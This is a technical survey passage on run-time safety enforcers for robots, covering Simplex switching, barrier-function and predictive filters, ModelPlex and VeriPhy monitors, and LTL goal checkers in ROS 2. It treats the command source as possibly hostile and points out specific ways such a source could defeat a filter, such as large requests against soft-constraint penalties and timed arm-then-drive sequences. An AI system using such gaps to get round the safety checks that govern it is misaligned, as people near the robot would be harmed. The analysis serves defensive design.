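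The liveness theorem establishes that a robot that is still moving and hasn't passed its waypoint can always reach it using permitted accelerations. The enforcer therefore doesn't achieve safety by making the waypoint unreachable, though a hostile controller can still choose accelerations that don't get the robot there. The safety proof took 279 manual steps and the liveness proof 589, with hundreds of thousands more automated. Because A, B, T and ε are symbols rather than fixed numbers, the proofs also apply to other robots that move in the same way.

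### From the proof to the robot's computer

A proof about equations protects a robot only if the robot behaves as the equations describe. Platzer (2019) points out in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* that renaming a verified model of a bouncing ball to "car" doesn't make any car safer.

A tool called ModelPlex deals with this by deriving two run-time tests from the verified model. The *controller monitor* checks each decision, using Feas and Go in this case. The *plant monitor* checks whether the measured motion fits the model's equations. Platzer's ball model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces, so a real ball would fail the plant monitor's test on its first bounce. Ordinary Simplex monitors check only the decisions and rely on the model being accurate.

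ModelPlex's tests use exact real numbers, which a processor can't handle. A second tool, VeriPhy, converts the tests into arithmetic a processor can do and compiles them to machine code, with a proof for each step. The compiled program checks and corrects the decisions of any controller connected to it.

Bohrer and colleagues tested the safety net in AirSim, a driving simulator, with a tolerance of 1 metre. They compared a crude controller that only steers hard left or hard right, three versions of a smoother one, and amateur human drivers. Each cell in the table below gives the share of failed controller checks, then the share of failed plant checks.

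| Driver | Medium turns | Tight turns | Wide, fast curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard left or right | 0.5% / 36.8% | 1.0% / 18.6% | Did not finish |
| Smooth, version 1 | 0.1% / 8.2% | 1.0% / 4.0% | 0.2% / 66% |
| Smooth, version 2 | 0.1% / 8.5% | 1.1% / 6.8% | 0.2% / 66% |
| Smooth, version 3 | 0.2% / 14% | 4.7% / 11% | 0.2% / 66% |
| Human | 1.1% / 41.3% | 3.6% / 21.1% | 0.3% / 48% |

There were no safety violations. The controllers' decisions rarely failed the checks, but none of these drivers was trying to break the rules, so the low failure rate is little evidence of what would happen in an attack. The plant failures matter more because the full guarantee no longer applies when the plant monitor fails, even though the safety net brakes. Bohrer and colleagues write that the guarantee holds most of the time, which is true of the two slower courses. On the fast course, at an average of about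 29.5 metres per second, it lapsed in two-thirds of the checks for the smooth controllers. The absence of violations on that course is a good test result, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The proof also assumes perfect sensing and trustworthy waypoints. A hijacked planner could put a waypoint on the far side of a shelf, and the safety net would not stop the robot from driving into the shelf on its way there.

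### Simplex on a physical robot

*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies Simplex to perception instead of control. The closest successor to the waypoint work is an October 2026 paper in which Jäger and colleagues ran Simplex on a physical delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path.

One design uses a simple path-following controller as the backup. It steers the robot back to its path instead of braking, which suits a pavement, where stopping may block people. A computer calculates the safe set for each range of path curvature before the robot sets out, which takes about 100 minutes for each version of the backup. While the robot is driving, the decision module uses only the sets that match the path ahead, so the command source can drive in more situations than it could with a single set covering every possible path. The backup returns control once the robot is well within a smaller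 region around the path.

The team injected a fault that reversed the source's steering. In a simulation that used the same equations as the proof, looking one 50-millisecond cycle ahead was enough to keep the robot within 1 metre in all 4,000 runs. The results were much worse in a more realistic simulator with wheel slip, and worse still on the robot itself.

| How far ahead the module looked | Largest deviation, realistic simulator | Largest deviation, physical robot | Backup takeovers on the robot | Violations on the robot |
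|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 48 | 27 |
| 0.25 s | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 58 | 36 |
| 0.5 s | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 129 | 3 |
| 0.75 s | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 70 | 0 |

The simulator figures come from one gentle circle and the robot's from three circles, two of them tighter, so the columns aren't exactly comparable. But the look-ahead that was sufficient in theory let the robot stray more than 11 metres. The model left out wheel slip, actuator delay and limits on acceleration, and the team compensated by trying longer look-aheads until the violations stopped. This was sensible, but it no longer gives a worst-case guarantee, and an attacker could search for steering commands that are worse than a simple reversal.

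All three violations at 0.5 seconds occurred when the module could choose between two versions of the backup. In the ideal simulation, that choice let the source stray an average of only about 3 centimetres farther before a takeover than the better single backup did, so offering the choice hardly seems worthwhile.

In a final test, a neural network trained on human driving steered the robot along an urban track, with a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds. The robot stayed within 41 centimetres of its path in all three runs, and the backup controller took over about once per run, for around a second at most. The decision module ran well within its 50-millisecond cycle, taking 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst over 81,749 cycles. Jäger and colleagues say the gap between those two figures still needs proper analysis.

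### Robots that can't simply stop

A backup controller needs a safe state to bring the robot to. For a cart, this is usually a standstill. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup may fly it in circles, and a spacecraft's backup may put it in a safe orbit.

The backup may also have to override a human. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and his F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Its automatic backup rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Pilots can switch this system off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that having this option helped pilots trust it. On a robot, a hostile command source must not be able to reach the off switch, and the same applies to Nav2's Collision Monitor.

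Legged robots are even harder to make safe. Industrial safety rules mostly assume that cutting a machine's power makes it safe, but a walking humanoid falls over when it loses power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the *fail-passive gap*. The humanoid's safe state is standing still, which requires power and working sensors and software.

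An abrupt halt can topple a legged robot, so stopping harder isn't necessarily safer. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first. The safe set therefore depends on where the robot is in its stride as well as on its speed.

A Siemens team built a 3 by 1.5 metre work cell around a Unitree G1. A *light curtain*, a row of beams that detects anyone who crosses it, guards the open side. When it is triggered, a safety controller outside the robot sends a stop order over a wireless safety link, and the robot's own balance software brings it to a standstill. Industry knows how to certify every step until the order leaves the safety controller. In a comparable Siemens system for ordinary machines, the last step is handled by a pair of switches that cut the power, with about 1.5 dangerous failures per billion hours. No such failure rate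 exists for the G1's balance software.

That software also accounts for most of the delay. The robot takes 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop, and Ding and colleagues put the worst-case total at about 1.1 seconds. That total appears to assume the typical wireless delay. With the longest delay the link allows before it forces a stop, their figures add up to about 1.27 seconds. The standard formula for placing a light curtain assumes that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second, so even 1.1 seconds requires at least 1.76 metres between the curtain and the robot, and more if the robot is walking towards the person. The shorter side of the cell is less than 1.76 metres.

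The team cut the communication link in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. Twelve trials without a fall are still consistent with a true fall rate of up to about 22%. The team has yet to test stopping distance and reliability.

In another 2026 project, Ding and colleagues train a neural network to predict whether a humanoid can still stop without falling, and trigger the backup while it still can. This is the Simplex switching rule with a learned safe set, so it offers a statistical guarantee at best.

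The G1's balance software runs on an onboard computer with no safety rating. An attacker who repeated Laflamme's takeover on an unpatched G1 could disable the backup controller as well as the command source. Cutting the power would still end the attack, but the robot would fall.

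## Correcting commands as little as possible with barrier functions and predictive filters

A Simplex decision module either leaves the source in control or takes control away. Barrier filters and predictive filters instead change each command by the smallest amount that keeps the robot safe, so an uncompromised source keeps most of its control even near an obstacle.

### How a barrier function limits a command

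A *control barrier function*, h, gives every state of the robot a number. The number is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside it. A barrier filter permits a command only if:

h′ ≥ −αh

Here h′ is the rate at which h would change under the command, and α is a positive number the designer chooses. The condition lets h fall quickly well inside the safe set but not at all at the edge, where h is zero.

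Suppose a robot is 1.5 metres from a wall and has to stay at least 0.5 metres away, so the remaining distance to that margin is h = 1 metre. Driving straight at the wall at speed v makes h fall at the rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 1 per second, the robot may travel at 1 metre per second, and the filter reduces a command for 3 metres per second to 1. Once the robot has moved half a metre closer, the limit is 0.5 metres per second. A robot that always drives at the limit gets ever closer to the margin but never reaches it.

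If several commands meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the request:

minimise ‖u − r‖² subject to h′ ≥ −αh and the limits of the motors

r is the requested command and u is the output. For many robots this is a *quadratic program*, a type of optimisation that computers solve quickly. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) is an early account, with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping as its examples.

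Picking the nearest safe command leaves the harmless parts of a request unchanged. If a robot that can move sideways receives a command for 3 metres per second towards a wall and 1 along it, the filter might reduce the speed towards the wall to 1 and leave the speed along it at 1. Scaling both speeds by the same factor would cut the speed along the wall to 0.33. A command to back away from the wall also passes unchanged, whereas a triggered stop zone in Nav2's Collision Monitor would block it.

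Nav2's approach zone permits a speed of x/T at a distance x, which is the same rule with no margin and α = 1/T. The default warning time, T = 2 seconds, gives α = 0.5 per second.

The filter works in cycles, so it needs a version of the condition for separate instants. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, give a general form, which for this example is:

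h at the next cycle ≥ (1 − αΔt) × h now

Δt is the length of a cycle. At 20 commands a second and α = 1, h must keep at least 95% of its value from one cycle to the next. The product αΔt must not exceed 1, or the robot could cross the edge within one cycle.

The guarantee covers any command source, by the same induction as for other enforcers, provided that every cycle has a permitted command and the robot can carry it out. *A Safety and Passivity Filter for Robot Teleoperation Systems* (Notomista and Cai, 2021) states the first condition explicitly. It describes a filter that corrects a human operator's commands, and its proof applies only if the optimisation always has a solution.

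### When no permitted command exists

The wall example assumed that the robot could change its speed at will. As the robot approaches the wall, its speed limit αh falls at a rate of αv, so it has to slow down at that rate. At 1 metre per second with α = 1, it has to brake at 1 metre per second squared. If it can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared, no command satisfies both the barrier condition and the braking limit, so the optimisation is *infeasible* and the robot exceeds its speed limit straight away.

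In this case the robot needs exactly 1 metre to stop, so it just stops at the margin, although a reaction time of 0.2 seconds would carry it 20 centimetres past. If it had started 2 metres from the margin, the filter would have permitted 2 metres per second. The robot would then have needed 4 metres to stop and would have hit the wall at about 1.2 metres per second.

The table compares the barrier's limits with the highest speed from which this robot can stop before the margin, ignoring reaction time.

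| Distance to the margin | Can stop from | Limit with α = 1 | Limit with α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 1.41 m/s | 2.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.00 m/s | 1.00 m/s | 0.50 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.71 m/s | 0.50 m/s | 0.25 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.32 m/s | 0.10 m/s | 0.05 m/s |

With α = 1, the filter permits too much speed far from the wall and is stricter than necessary close to it. A robot with top speed V and maximum deceleration b can always follow the limit if αV ≤ b. With these brakes and a top speed of 1 metre per second, α can be at most 0.5, and the robot has to start slowing down 2 metres before the margin.

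*BubbleCBF* (2026) proves a similar result for carts with two driven wheels. A small enough gain (the counterpart of α) keeps the optimisation feasible, however low the limit on the cart's inputs. But the model assumes the cart stops instantly when its command is zero, so the result doesn't cover weak brakes.

*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) presents tests that a designer can run in advance for robots with linear equations of motion. The tests certify a region in which the filter always has a solution and identify conflicts that no choice of gain can remove.

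Extra caution can also cause infeasibility. The filter in *Reach-Stabilize Control of Control-Affine Systems with Unknown Affine Parameters* (2026) adds a safety margin while it is still estimating the robot's properties. The margin is largest at the start, and a larger margin requires stronger control action. The paper's proof assumes that a solution exists. Each obstacle also adds a condition that the command must meet, so there might be no permitted command when two people approach the robot from opposite sides.

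A designer therefore has to decide what the filter does when it finds no solution. One option is to brake fully. Another is a *soft constraint*, which allows a violation of size ε but adds a penalty for it to the quantity the filter minimises. Schoellig and colleagues explain that in convex problems, a large enough linear penalty makes the filter violate the constraint only when the strict version has no solution.

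The penalty weight λ needed to enforce a limit depends on the request, which matters when the source is hostile. Suppose the speed limit is 1 metre per second and the filter chooses the output speed v and the violation ε ≥ 0 to minimise (v − r)² + λε subject to v ≤ 1 + ε, where r is the requested speed. For requests above the limit, the output stays at 1 only if λ is at least 2(r − 1). A λ of 10 is enough for requests up to 6 metres per second, but a request for 8 produces an output of 3. A hostile source could therefore exceed the limit by requesting a high enough speed. Clamping requests to a fixed maximum before they reach the filter, and setting λ high enough for that maximum, prevents this.

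Even a filter that always has a solution can leave a robot stuck when its commands aren't compromised. If the goal is directly behind a round pillar and the planner always steers straight toward the goal, the filter keeps removing the forward motion and the robot stops in front of the pillar. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) notes that a filter can create several unwanted resting points and that some can be stable, so a robot that comes near a stable one settles there.

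*Not an Accident* (October 2026), a study of humanoid robots, found that legitimate-looking requests could lead such filters into states they could not recover from.

### Searching for a safe continuation

A predictive filter looks further ahead than the next cycle. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, described one that repeats these steps:

1. It searches for a sequence of N commands that keeps the robot within its limits and ends in a *terminal safe set*, such as standing still. The first command has to be as close as possible to the request.
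2. If it finds a sequence, the robot carries out the first command.
3. If it finds none, it plans over the steps that remain of the last successful plan. With an accurate model, that plan still leads to the terminal set.
4. Once those steps have run out, a simple controller keeps the robot in the terminal set.

Black-Box Simplex also keeps a safe plan in reserve, but it can only accept or reject the source's command. A predictive filter can modify the command.

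To see the difference, suppose the robot with the weak brakes can also accelerate at 0.5 metres per second squared. It is 1 metre from the margin and moving towards it at 0.8 metres per second, and a hostile source requests full acceleration every 0.2 seconds.

- The first request would bring the robot to 0.9 metres per second with 0.83 metres left. It could stop from there in 0.81 metres, so the filter passes the request.
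- The second would bring it to 1 metre per second with 0.64 metres left, and stopping would take a full metre. The nearest acceleration with a safe continuation is −0.44 metres per second squared, so the robot brakes at almost full strength.

The robot was moving at 0.9 metres per second when it was 0.83 metres from the margin. The barrier filter with α = 0.5 would have limited its speed to 0.42 metres per second at that distance.

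The plan has to be long enough for the robot to reach the terminal set. A one-second plan can end at a standstill only if this robot starts at 0.5 metres per second or less. A short horizon therefore limits how fast the robot can go, but doesn't make it less safe.

The main drawback of predictive filters is the computation they need. A barrier filter optimizes over one step, while a predictive filter optimizes over N steps. For a robot with linear motion and simple limits, this is still a quadratic program. Otherwise the problem is harder, and a solver may miss the best answer. A third method, *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability*, does most of its computation in advance by calculating the largest possible safe set on a grid. Schoellig and colleagues note that this computation grows exponentially with the number of quantities that describe the robot. With 100 values for each of two position coordinates,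 heading and speed, the grid has 100 million points. Adding two more quantities raises that to a trillion.

Predictive filters also depend on an accurate model of the robot. In a later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail. They add a second optimisation with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the robot back to states where the original filter works. They demonstrated it on numerical examples.

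The 2018 filter allows for a model learned from data and guarantees safety with a chosen probability. The uncertainty is about how the robot moves, not which commands arrive, so a hostile source doesn't invalidate the probability as long as the estimate of the model's error is right. The paper's only test was on a simulated pendulum.

### Tests with deliberately bad commands

In *Neural Control Barrier Functions for Safe Navigation*, Harms, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) describe an early test on a physical robot. They trained a neural network in simulation to compute h from a drone's speed and 32 lidar distances, and used it to filter commands on a 2.6-kilogram four-rotor drone. In a forest, a pilot tried to steer the drone into tree trunks and foliage, but the filter slowed it and turned it aside. In a corridor, the drone received a constant command to accelerate forwards at 2 metres per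 second squared, and the filter guided it round the obstacles and stopped it in front of the last one. Harms and colleagues report no collisions in either place, but they don't give the number of flights.

The simulations, which are easier to judge, covered nine settings with 1,000 drone flights in each. Every flight took place in a walled area under the same constant forward command, which would have caused a collision without the filter. The table gives the share of flights without a collision.

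| Conditions | 3 pillars | 5 pillars | 10 pillars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect lidar, no delay | 97.0% | 97.2% | 99.7% |
| Lidar noise of 2 cm | 97.8% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| The same noise and a delay of 0.1 s | 95.0% | 97.0% | 98.3% |

The worst setting had 50 crashes in 1,000 flights. Oddly, the drone did better among more pillars, perhaps because it had less room to build up speed.

Some crashes are unsurprising, because the network had learned the barrier function imperfectly and the filter used soft constraints. The safe controller trained alongside the network broke the barrier condition in 1.1% of about 256,000 test states. The proof assumes a valid barrier function, so it doesn't cover the trained network.

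*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, March 2026) reports tests of a filter on VISTA, a modified F-16. The filter continually predicts what would happen if a backup manoeuvre began now. When the aircraft is far from a limit, the filter passes the pilot's command unchanged. As the aircraft gets closer, the filter mixes in more of the backup manoeuvre, until the backup has full control. This method avoids solving an optimisation problem in flight.

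The team flew 14 scenarios in five flights, with limits on acceleration forces, altitude and the area where the aircraft could fly. Every limit held, even when the pilot tried to break it. This is a harder test than a random controller fault, but 14 scenarios cover very few of the command sequences that a hostile program could send.

Yoo, Lee and colleagues (September 2026) ran the test closest to an ordinary mobile robot. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, they built a filter for a wheeled robot with a single forward-facing camera. They wrote a conventional barrier filter, the teacher, which reads the positions of obstacles and people from a simulator. They then trained a neural network, the student, to produce the teacher's corrected commands from three camera images, the robot's speed and the requested command. The student takes 9.2 milliseconds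 per command on the robot's computer.

The team compared it in simulation with two earlier camera-based filters, using three navigation programs in three places and running 100 trials for each of the nine combinations. The results are averages over all nine.

| Filter | Trials without a collision | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 48.9% |
| NeRF-CBF | 66.4% | 37.0% |
| SAFER-Splat | 72.7% | 63.0% |
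| Student | 86.1% | 74.0% |
| Teacher | 91.5% | 76.8% |

Both earlier filters received the moving person's true position, but they were designed for static scenes. With NeRF-CBF, the robot collided less often but reached fewer goals than with no filter, partly because NeRF-CBF stops the robot whenever it finds no acceptable command.

The team then ran 180 trials on the physical robot, half of them with the filter.

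| | Goals reached | Collisions with people | Collisions with objects | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without filter (90 trials) | 37 | 29 | 22 | 2 |
| With filter (90 trials) | 62 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

This is a large improvement, but the robot still collided with something in 19 of 90 trials, and none of the three navigation programs was designed to cause collisions. In a separate test, the source kept commanding the robot to drive straight ahead at 0.75 metres per second, whatever was in the way. The filter stopped the robot to let people pass and steered it away from a wall and another obstacle. Yoo and colleagues show four examples but don't report the number of trials or failures, so the test shows that the filter can override a persistently unsafe source, but not how reliably it does so.

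The student also offers no worst-case guarantee, because it replaces the optimisation with a network and nothing checks the network's output against the barrier condition. The team discarded training samples in which the teacher's optimisation had not reached a solution, so the student had no examples from those situations. The team also trained it separately for each place, using a virtual copy. Extending the filter to unfamiliar places is still future work.

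### Checking both the plan and the command

A filter that acts only on commands can interfere with a planner that doesn't account for the filter's limits. *KEPT* (Kim and Kim, October 2026) applies nearly the same braking condition twice, when the planner proposes a route and again at every command. Kim and Kim tested the method on a simulated drone in a tunnel, with and without fog.

Fog makes walls appear farther away than they are, so KEPT surrounds the mapped walls with a *keepout*, a region that the drone must not enter. KEPT sets the keepout's width with *conformal prediction*, which ranks the errors in earlier recordings and picks a margin large enough for a chosen share of them, here 90%. KEPT uses a separate margin for denser fog. On smoke recordings that Kim and Kim had set aside, the margins were large enough for 90.0% of the unsafe points.

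For each part of the keepout, the barrier function includes the stopping distance:

h = d − m − v²/(2b)

d is the distance to the keepout, v is the speed towards it, b is the braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, and m is a 4-centimetre allowance for the drone straying from its planned path. At 1.5 metres per second, the drone has to start braking 60 centimetres before the keepout. The check on commands adds 7.5 centimetres, because the drone's braking takes time to build up.

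Kim and Kim compared four versions in 189 matched cases.

| Version | Flights that entered the keepout | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Usual planner, with the keepout as an obstacle | 27 | 126 |
| Command filter only | 10 | 128 |
| Plan-time braking rule only | 7 | 126 |
| KEPT, both checks | 8 | 132 |

The keepout extends at least 46 centimetres beyond the positions where the drone would be too close to a wall, so the drone can enter it without hitting one. The drop from 27 to 8 entries is convincing with one of the two sets of margins the team tried (p = 0.004) but not with the other (p = 0.15). The difference in goals could easily be due to chance. Either check alone produced most of the improvement.

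If the planner may be compromised, the second row matters most, because an attacker who controls the planner can skip the planner's own check. The experiment had no hostile commands, so the figure of 10 entries applies only to an uncompromised planner.

In about 5% of its cycles, the command filter found no permitted command and braked as hard as possible. The barrier function never became negative in those cycles. But in 15 attempted flights in clear air, KEPT rejected every plan from the start and the drone never set off.

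The 90% figure is a statistical guarantee for individual points on the map. Kim and Kim acknowledge that it doesn't automatically apply to the points the drone visits, because the planner selects those points from the same faulty map.

### How many reachable goals a filter blocks

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026), Mootz, Amani and Akhavian counted both collisions and goals reached for filters that work on a robot's compressed view of the world. A *world model* is a neural network that predicts what will happen next. It first reduces each camera image to a short list of numbers, called a *latent*. If the latent leaves out an obstacle, a filter that reads it can't distinguish a blocked path from a clear one, so it must refuse both or accept both.

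The task was to push a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. Mootz and colleagues built three filters and set each to accept about 2% of dangerous actions. When a filter refused an action, the ball braked. In 109 of the 150 episodes, the goal was reachable without passing the block.

| Filter | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached | Episodes that ended in a contact |
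|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 48% |
| Reads the planner's latent | 30% | 39% | 4% |
| Reads a latent trained partly on safety | 32% | 32% | 1% |
| Reads a separate latent trained only on safety | 19% | 72% | 7% |
| Reads the true position of the block | 26% | 74% | 3% |

The first two learned filters roughly halved the number of goals reached. With the third, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, with slightly more contacts than with the other two. When the team used a stricter setting that lowered the share of accepted dangerous actions to 0.2%, the filter on the planner's latent refused 67% of safe actions.

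The team also prepared 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block was, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent gave the same output for both scenes in every pair. The camera images showed the block, but the latent did not retain its position.

That filter accepted 1.8% of dangerous actions overall, which met its 2% target, but it accepted 15.3% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. The target is an average over all the dangers in the recorded data, most of which involved walls, and a hostile source could concentrate on the block. The filter with the separate latent accepted 2.9% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block, still above the target. All of these results come from one simulated maze, and Mootz and colleagues have not yet tried the comparison on a physical robot.

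## Blocking unsafe goals, waypoints and plans

The filters described so far act on velocity commands, which don't specify the robot's destination or purpose. Suppose a hijacked planner sends a warehouse cart to a room 40 metres away where staff are spraying solvent. At 1 metre per second, the trip takes 40 seconds and about 800 velocity commands, all of which can stay within the speed limit and keep the cart clear of obstacles. A system that also checks the goal can reject the trip before the cart moves.

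A velocity filter with a map of the room could stop the cart at the door, but the cart might then block the corridor while the planner keeps sending it forwards. Other harmful requests, such as opening the gripper while the robot carries a box past someone, never become velocity commands.

### From a request to a decision

A check on goals has four steps:

1. Intercept the request before it reaches the program that would carry it out.
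2. Resolve it to places and objects on the robot's map.
3. Test it against keep-out areas and against rules on order and timing.
4. Forward it, repair it or reject it.

The second step is harder than it looks, because a goal such as (12.4, 3.1) means nothing without its coordinate frame, and a lookup for "the room by the lift" can return the wrong room. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, discuss CORE, a system that infers no-go areas from camera images. In 30 trials on a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misreading the situation or misplacing the boundary, and none came from failing to enforce a correct boundary.

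The third step has to cover the route as well as the destination. Suppose a keep-out area extends from 4 to 6 metres along x and from 0 to 3 metres along y. The waypoints (3, 1) and (7, 1) are both outside it, but the straight line between them crosses it. Like obstacles, the area has to be enlarged to allow for the robot's size.

Kim and Kim add the keepout area to their simulated drone's planner by changing the occupancy query that the route search and the path optimiser both use. The query returns "occupied" for every cell in the keepout, and the planner needs no other change. If the planner may be compromised, a separate program has to test each path it produces.

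Repairing an unsafe plan is harder than rejecting it. If a request is to collect a parcel, leave it in a stairwell and then recharge, deleting the unsafe middle task leaves the robot at its charger still holding the parcel, so the edited plan needs another check. The method in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) writes and checks a separate plan for each relevant safety rule, then merges them step by step into one plan that satisfies every rule. The aim is to keep the legitimate parts of a request that contains an unsafe task.

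### A rule about order, checked on a plan

*Linear temporal logic* is a notation for rules about sequences. Its main operators are G (always), F (eventually), X (next) and U (until), along with ! for "not" and → for "implies". A keep-out rule is short:

G(!goto(cold_store))

A rule on order might forbid the robot from going to the cold store until it has inspected the door:

!goto(cold_store) U inspect(door)

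A checker turns this into an automaton that starts in a *waiting* state. An inspection moves it to *cleared*, and a trip to the cold store before any inspection moves it to *broken*. Here it runs on two plans with the same three actions.

| Step | First plan | State | Second plan | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | goto(corridor) | Waiting | goto(corridor) | Waiting |
| 2 | goto(cold_store) | Broken | inspect(door) | Cleared |
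| 3 | inspect(door) | Broken | goto(cold_store) | Cleared |

The checker accepts the second plan and rejects the first, whoever wrote them. But the rule has a flaw. A plan that only sends the robot to its charger ends in the waiting state, and the checker rejects that too, because the standard "until" requires the inspection to happen eventually. To allow such plans, the designer has to add an alternative, with | for "or":

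G(!goto(cold_store)) | (!goto(cold_store) U inspect(door))

The check also covers only action names, so a hostile planner can include inspect(door) and ignore the result. Tsai and colleagues point out that a completed step in a plan doesn't prove that the physical change occurred, so a rule that lifts a restriction should depend on a measurement, such as a reading from a sensor on the door.

### Intercepting goals in ROS 2

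*ROSMonitoring in Action* (Paltrinieri and Ferrando, 2026) describes an enforcer for ROS 2 actions, the mechanism through which Nav2 receives its goals. Each action uses three request-and-reply services, which send a goal, fetch its result and cancel it, and two topics, which report progress and status. The enforcer relays all five and matches their messages by goal identifier. A separate program, the *oracle*, holds the rules and returns a verdict on each message.

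If a new goal breaks a rule, the enforcer doesn't forward it and replies that the goal was refused, because silently dropping it would leave the sender waiting for an answer. If the violation appears only after the action server has accepted the goal, the enforcer has to ask the server to cancel it, since hiding progress messages from the sender wouldn't stop the robot. Cancelling a goal is weaker protection than refusing it, because the robot may already be moving and stopping it depends on the server carrying out the cancellation.

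The tests used a simulated Husky, a wheeled robot, with an arm and a gripper. Nav2 controlled the driving and a separate package, MoveIt 2, planned the arm's movements, so neither had the full state of the robot. The oracle enforced three rules:

- G(nav_request → (arm_stowed | arm_carry)): driving may start only with the arm folded or in its carrying pose.
- G(arm_request → !navigation_active): no new arm movement during a drive.
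- G(gripper_open_request → !navigation_active): no opening the gripper during a drive.

In the first scenario, the robot set off on a five-metre drive and then received an order to unfold its arm. Without the enforcer, the arm moved while the robot was driving. With it, the arm stayed folded and the drive continued. In the second, the robot was carrying a box and received an order to open its gripper after two metres. The robot dropped the box without the enforcer and held it with the enforcer.

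These runs show that the interception works and that refusing one goal leaves another running. They are weak evidence of security because both scenarios were scripted, no program tried to bypass the rules, and neither scenario included a drive that the first rule should have refused.

The three rules also leave a gap. A hostile source can order the arm to unfold while the robot is parked, which the rules allow, and then order a drive a fraction of a second later. If the arm is still close enough to its folded pose to count as stowed, the first rule allows the drive, and the arm unfolds while the robot is moving. A fourth rule, that no drive may start while an arm movement is active, would close the gap. Designers have to search for unsafe command sequences like this one that their rules allow.

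The enforcer's delay wouldn't be noticeable on a navigation robot that receives one goal per task. In a benchmark of very short actions, the enforcer typically added 5 to 17 milliseconds per action, depending on how much data the action returned. This made the benchmark run about 6.5 times slower at the median. The oracle in this benchmark approved everything without evaluating a rule, and the goals ran one at a time. Simultaneous goals would have to queue for a single connection to the oracle.

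### Repairing a planned trajectory

A goal arrives once per task, so an enforcer can simply reject it. A self-driving car gets a stream of new trajectories and can't keep driving if the enforcer rejects them all. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) edits the trajectories instead. It sits between the planner and the controller of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and applies Chinese traffic laws written in *signal temporal logic*, which adds measured quantities and time limits to the operators above.

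The enforcer computes a score, called *robustness*, for how close a trajectory comes to breaking a rule. For the rule that speed must stay below 90 km/h, the score is 90 minus the highest planned speed, so a trajectory that peaks at 85 km/h scores 5. A score of zero or less means a violation. When two conditions must both hold, the enforcer uses the lower of their scores.

In Sun and colleagues' worked example, a car is 44 metres from a stop line and the light is about to turn red. The plan puts the car 8.15 metres short of the line after 6 seconds and 0.75 metres past it after 8. The enforcer repairs the plan as follows:

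1. It scores longer and longer stretches of the plan and gets 42, 28.66, 17.17 and 6.15. With a warning threshold of 10, the waypoint at 6 seconds is the first problem.
2. It computes how much the score would change with each quantity it can alter. The score rises by 0.5 for each extra metre to the line and hardly changes with speed.
3. It moves the waypoint back by (10 − 6.15)/0.5 = 7.7 metres.

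The score for that stretch rises to 13.85, but the last waypoint is still past the line. If followed exactly, the repaired plan would have the car cover 3.3 metres in two seconds and 16.6 metres in the next two. The method ignores how waypoints depend on one another and relies on Apollo to keep replanning. Sun and colleagues prove that each repair raises the score, but they don't prove that the final score is above zero, so a hostile planner could still break the law.

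The enforcer was tested at three simulated junctions where Apollo often broke traffic-light rules. The table gives the number of runs out of 100 that obeyed those rules.

| Junction | Apollo alone | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 73 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 26 | 95 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 50 | 43 |

At the first two junctions, Apollo wrongly hesitated at a green light, so the repairs made the car drive on. At the busy T-junction, Apollo's own stop commands overrode the repairs. With a threshold of 1.0, the enforcer edited many acceptable trajectories and the results were much worse. The check took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and always less than 12, so running time wasn't the obstacle. The method assumes accurate sensor data.

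*EvoPlan* (2026) learns a rule from demonstrations instead of requiring someone to write it. It then checks each sequence of waypoints against that rule before and during execution, in simulation and on a wheeled Jackal robot. Anyone who can alter the demonstrations can alter the rule, so the demonstrations must be trusted too.

### RoboGuard

Fixed rules work well when the designer can list the forbidden places in advance, but a robot exploring an office may find a person, a knife or a building site that nobody listed. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules for each new map and a fixed algorithm to apply them.

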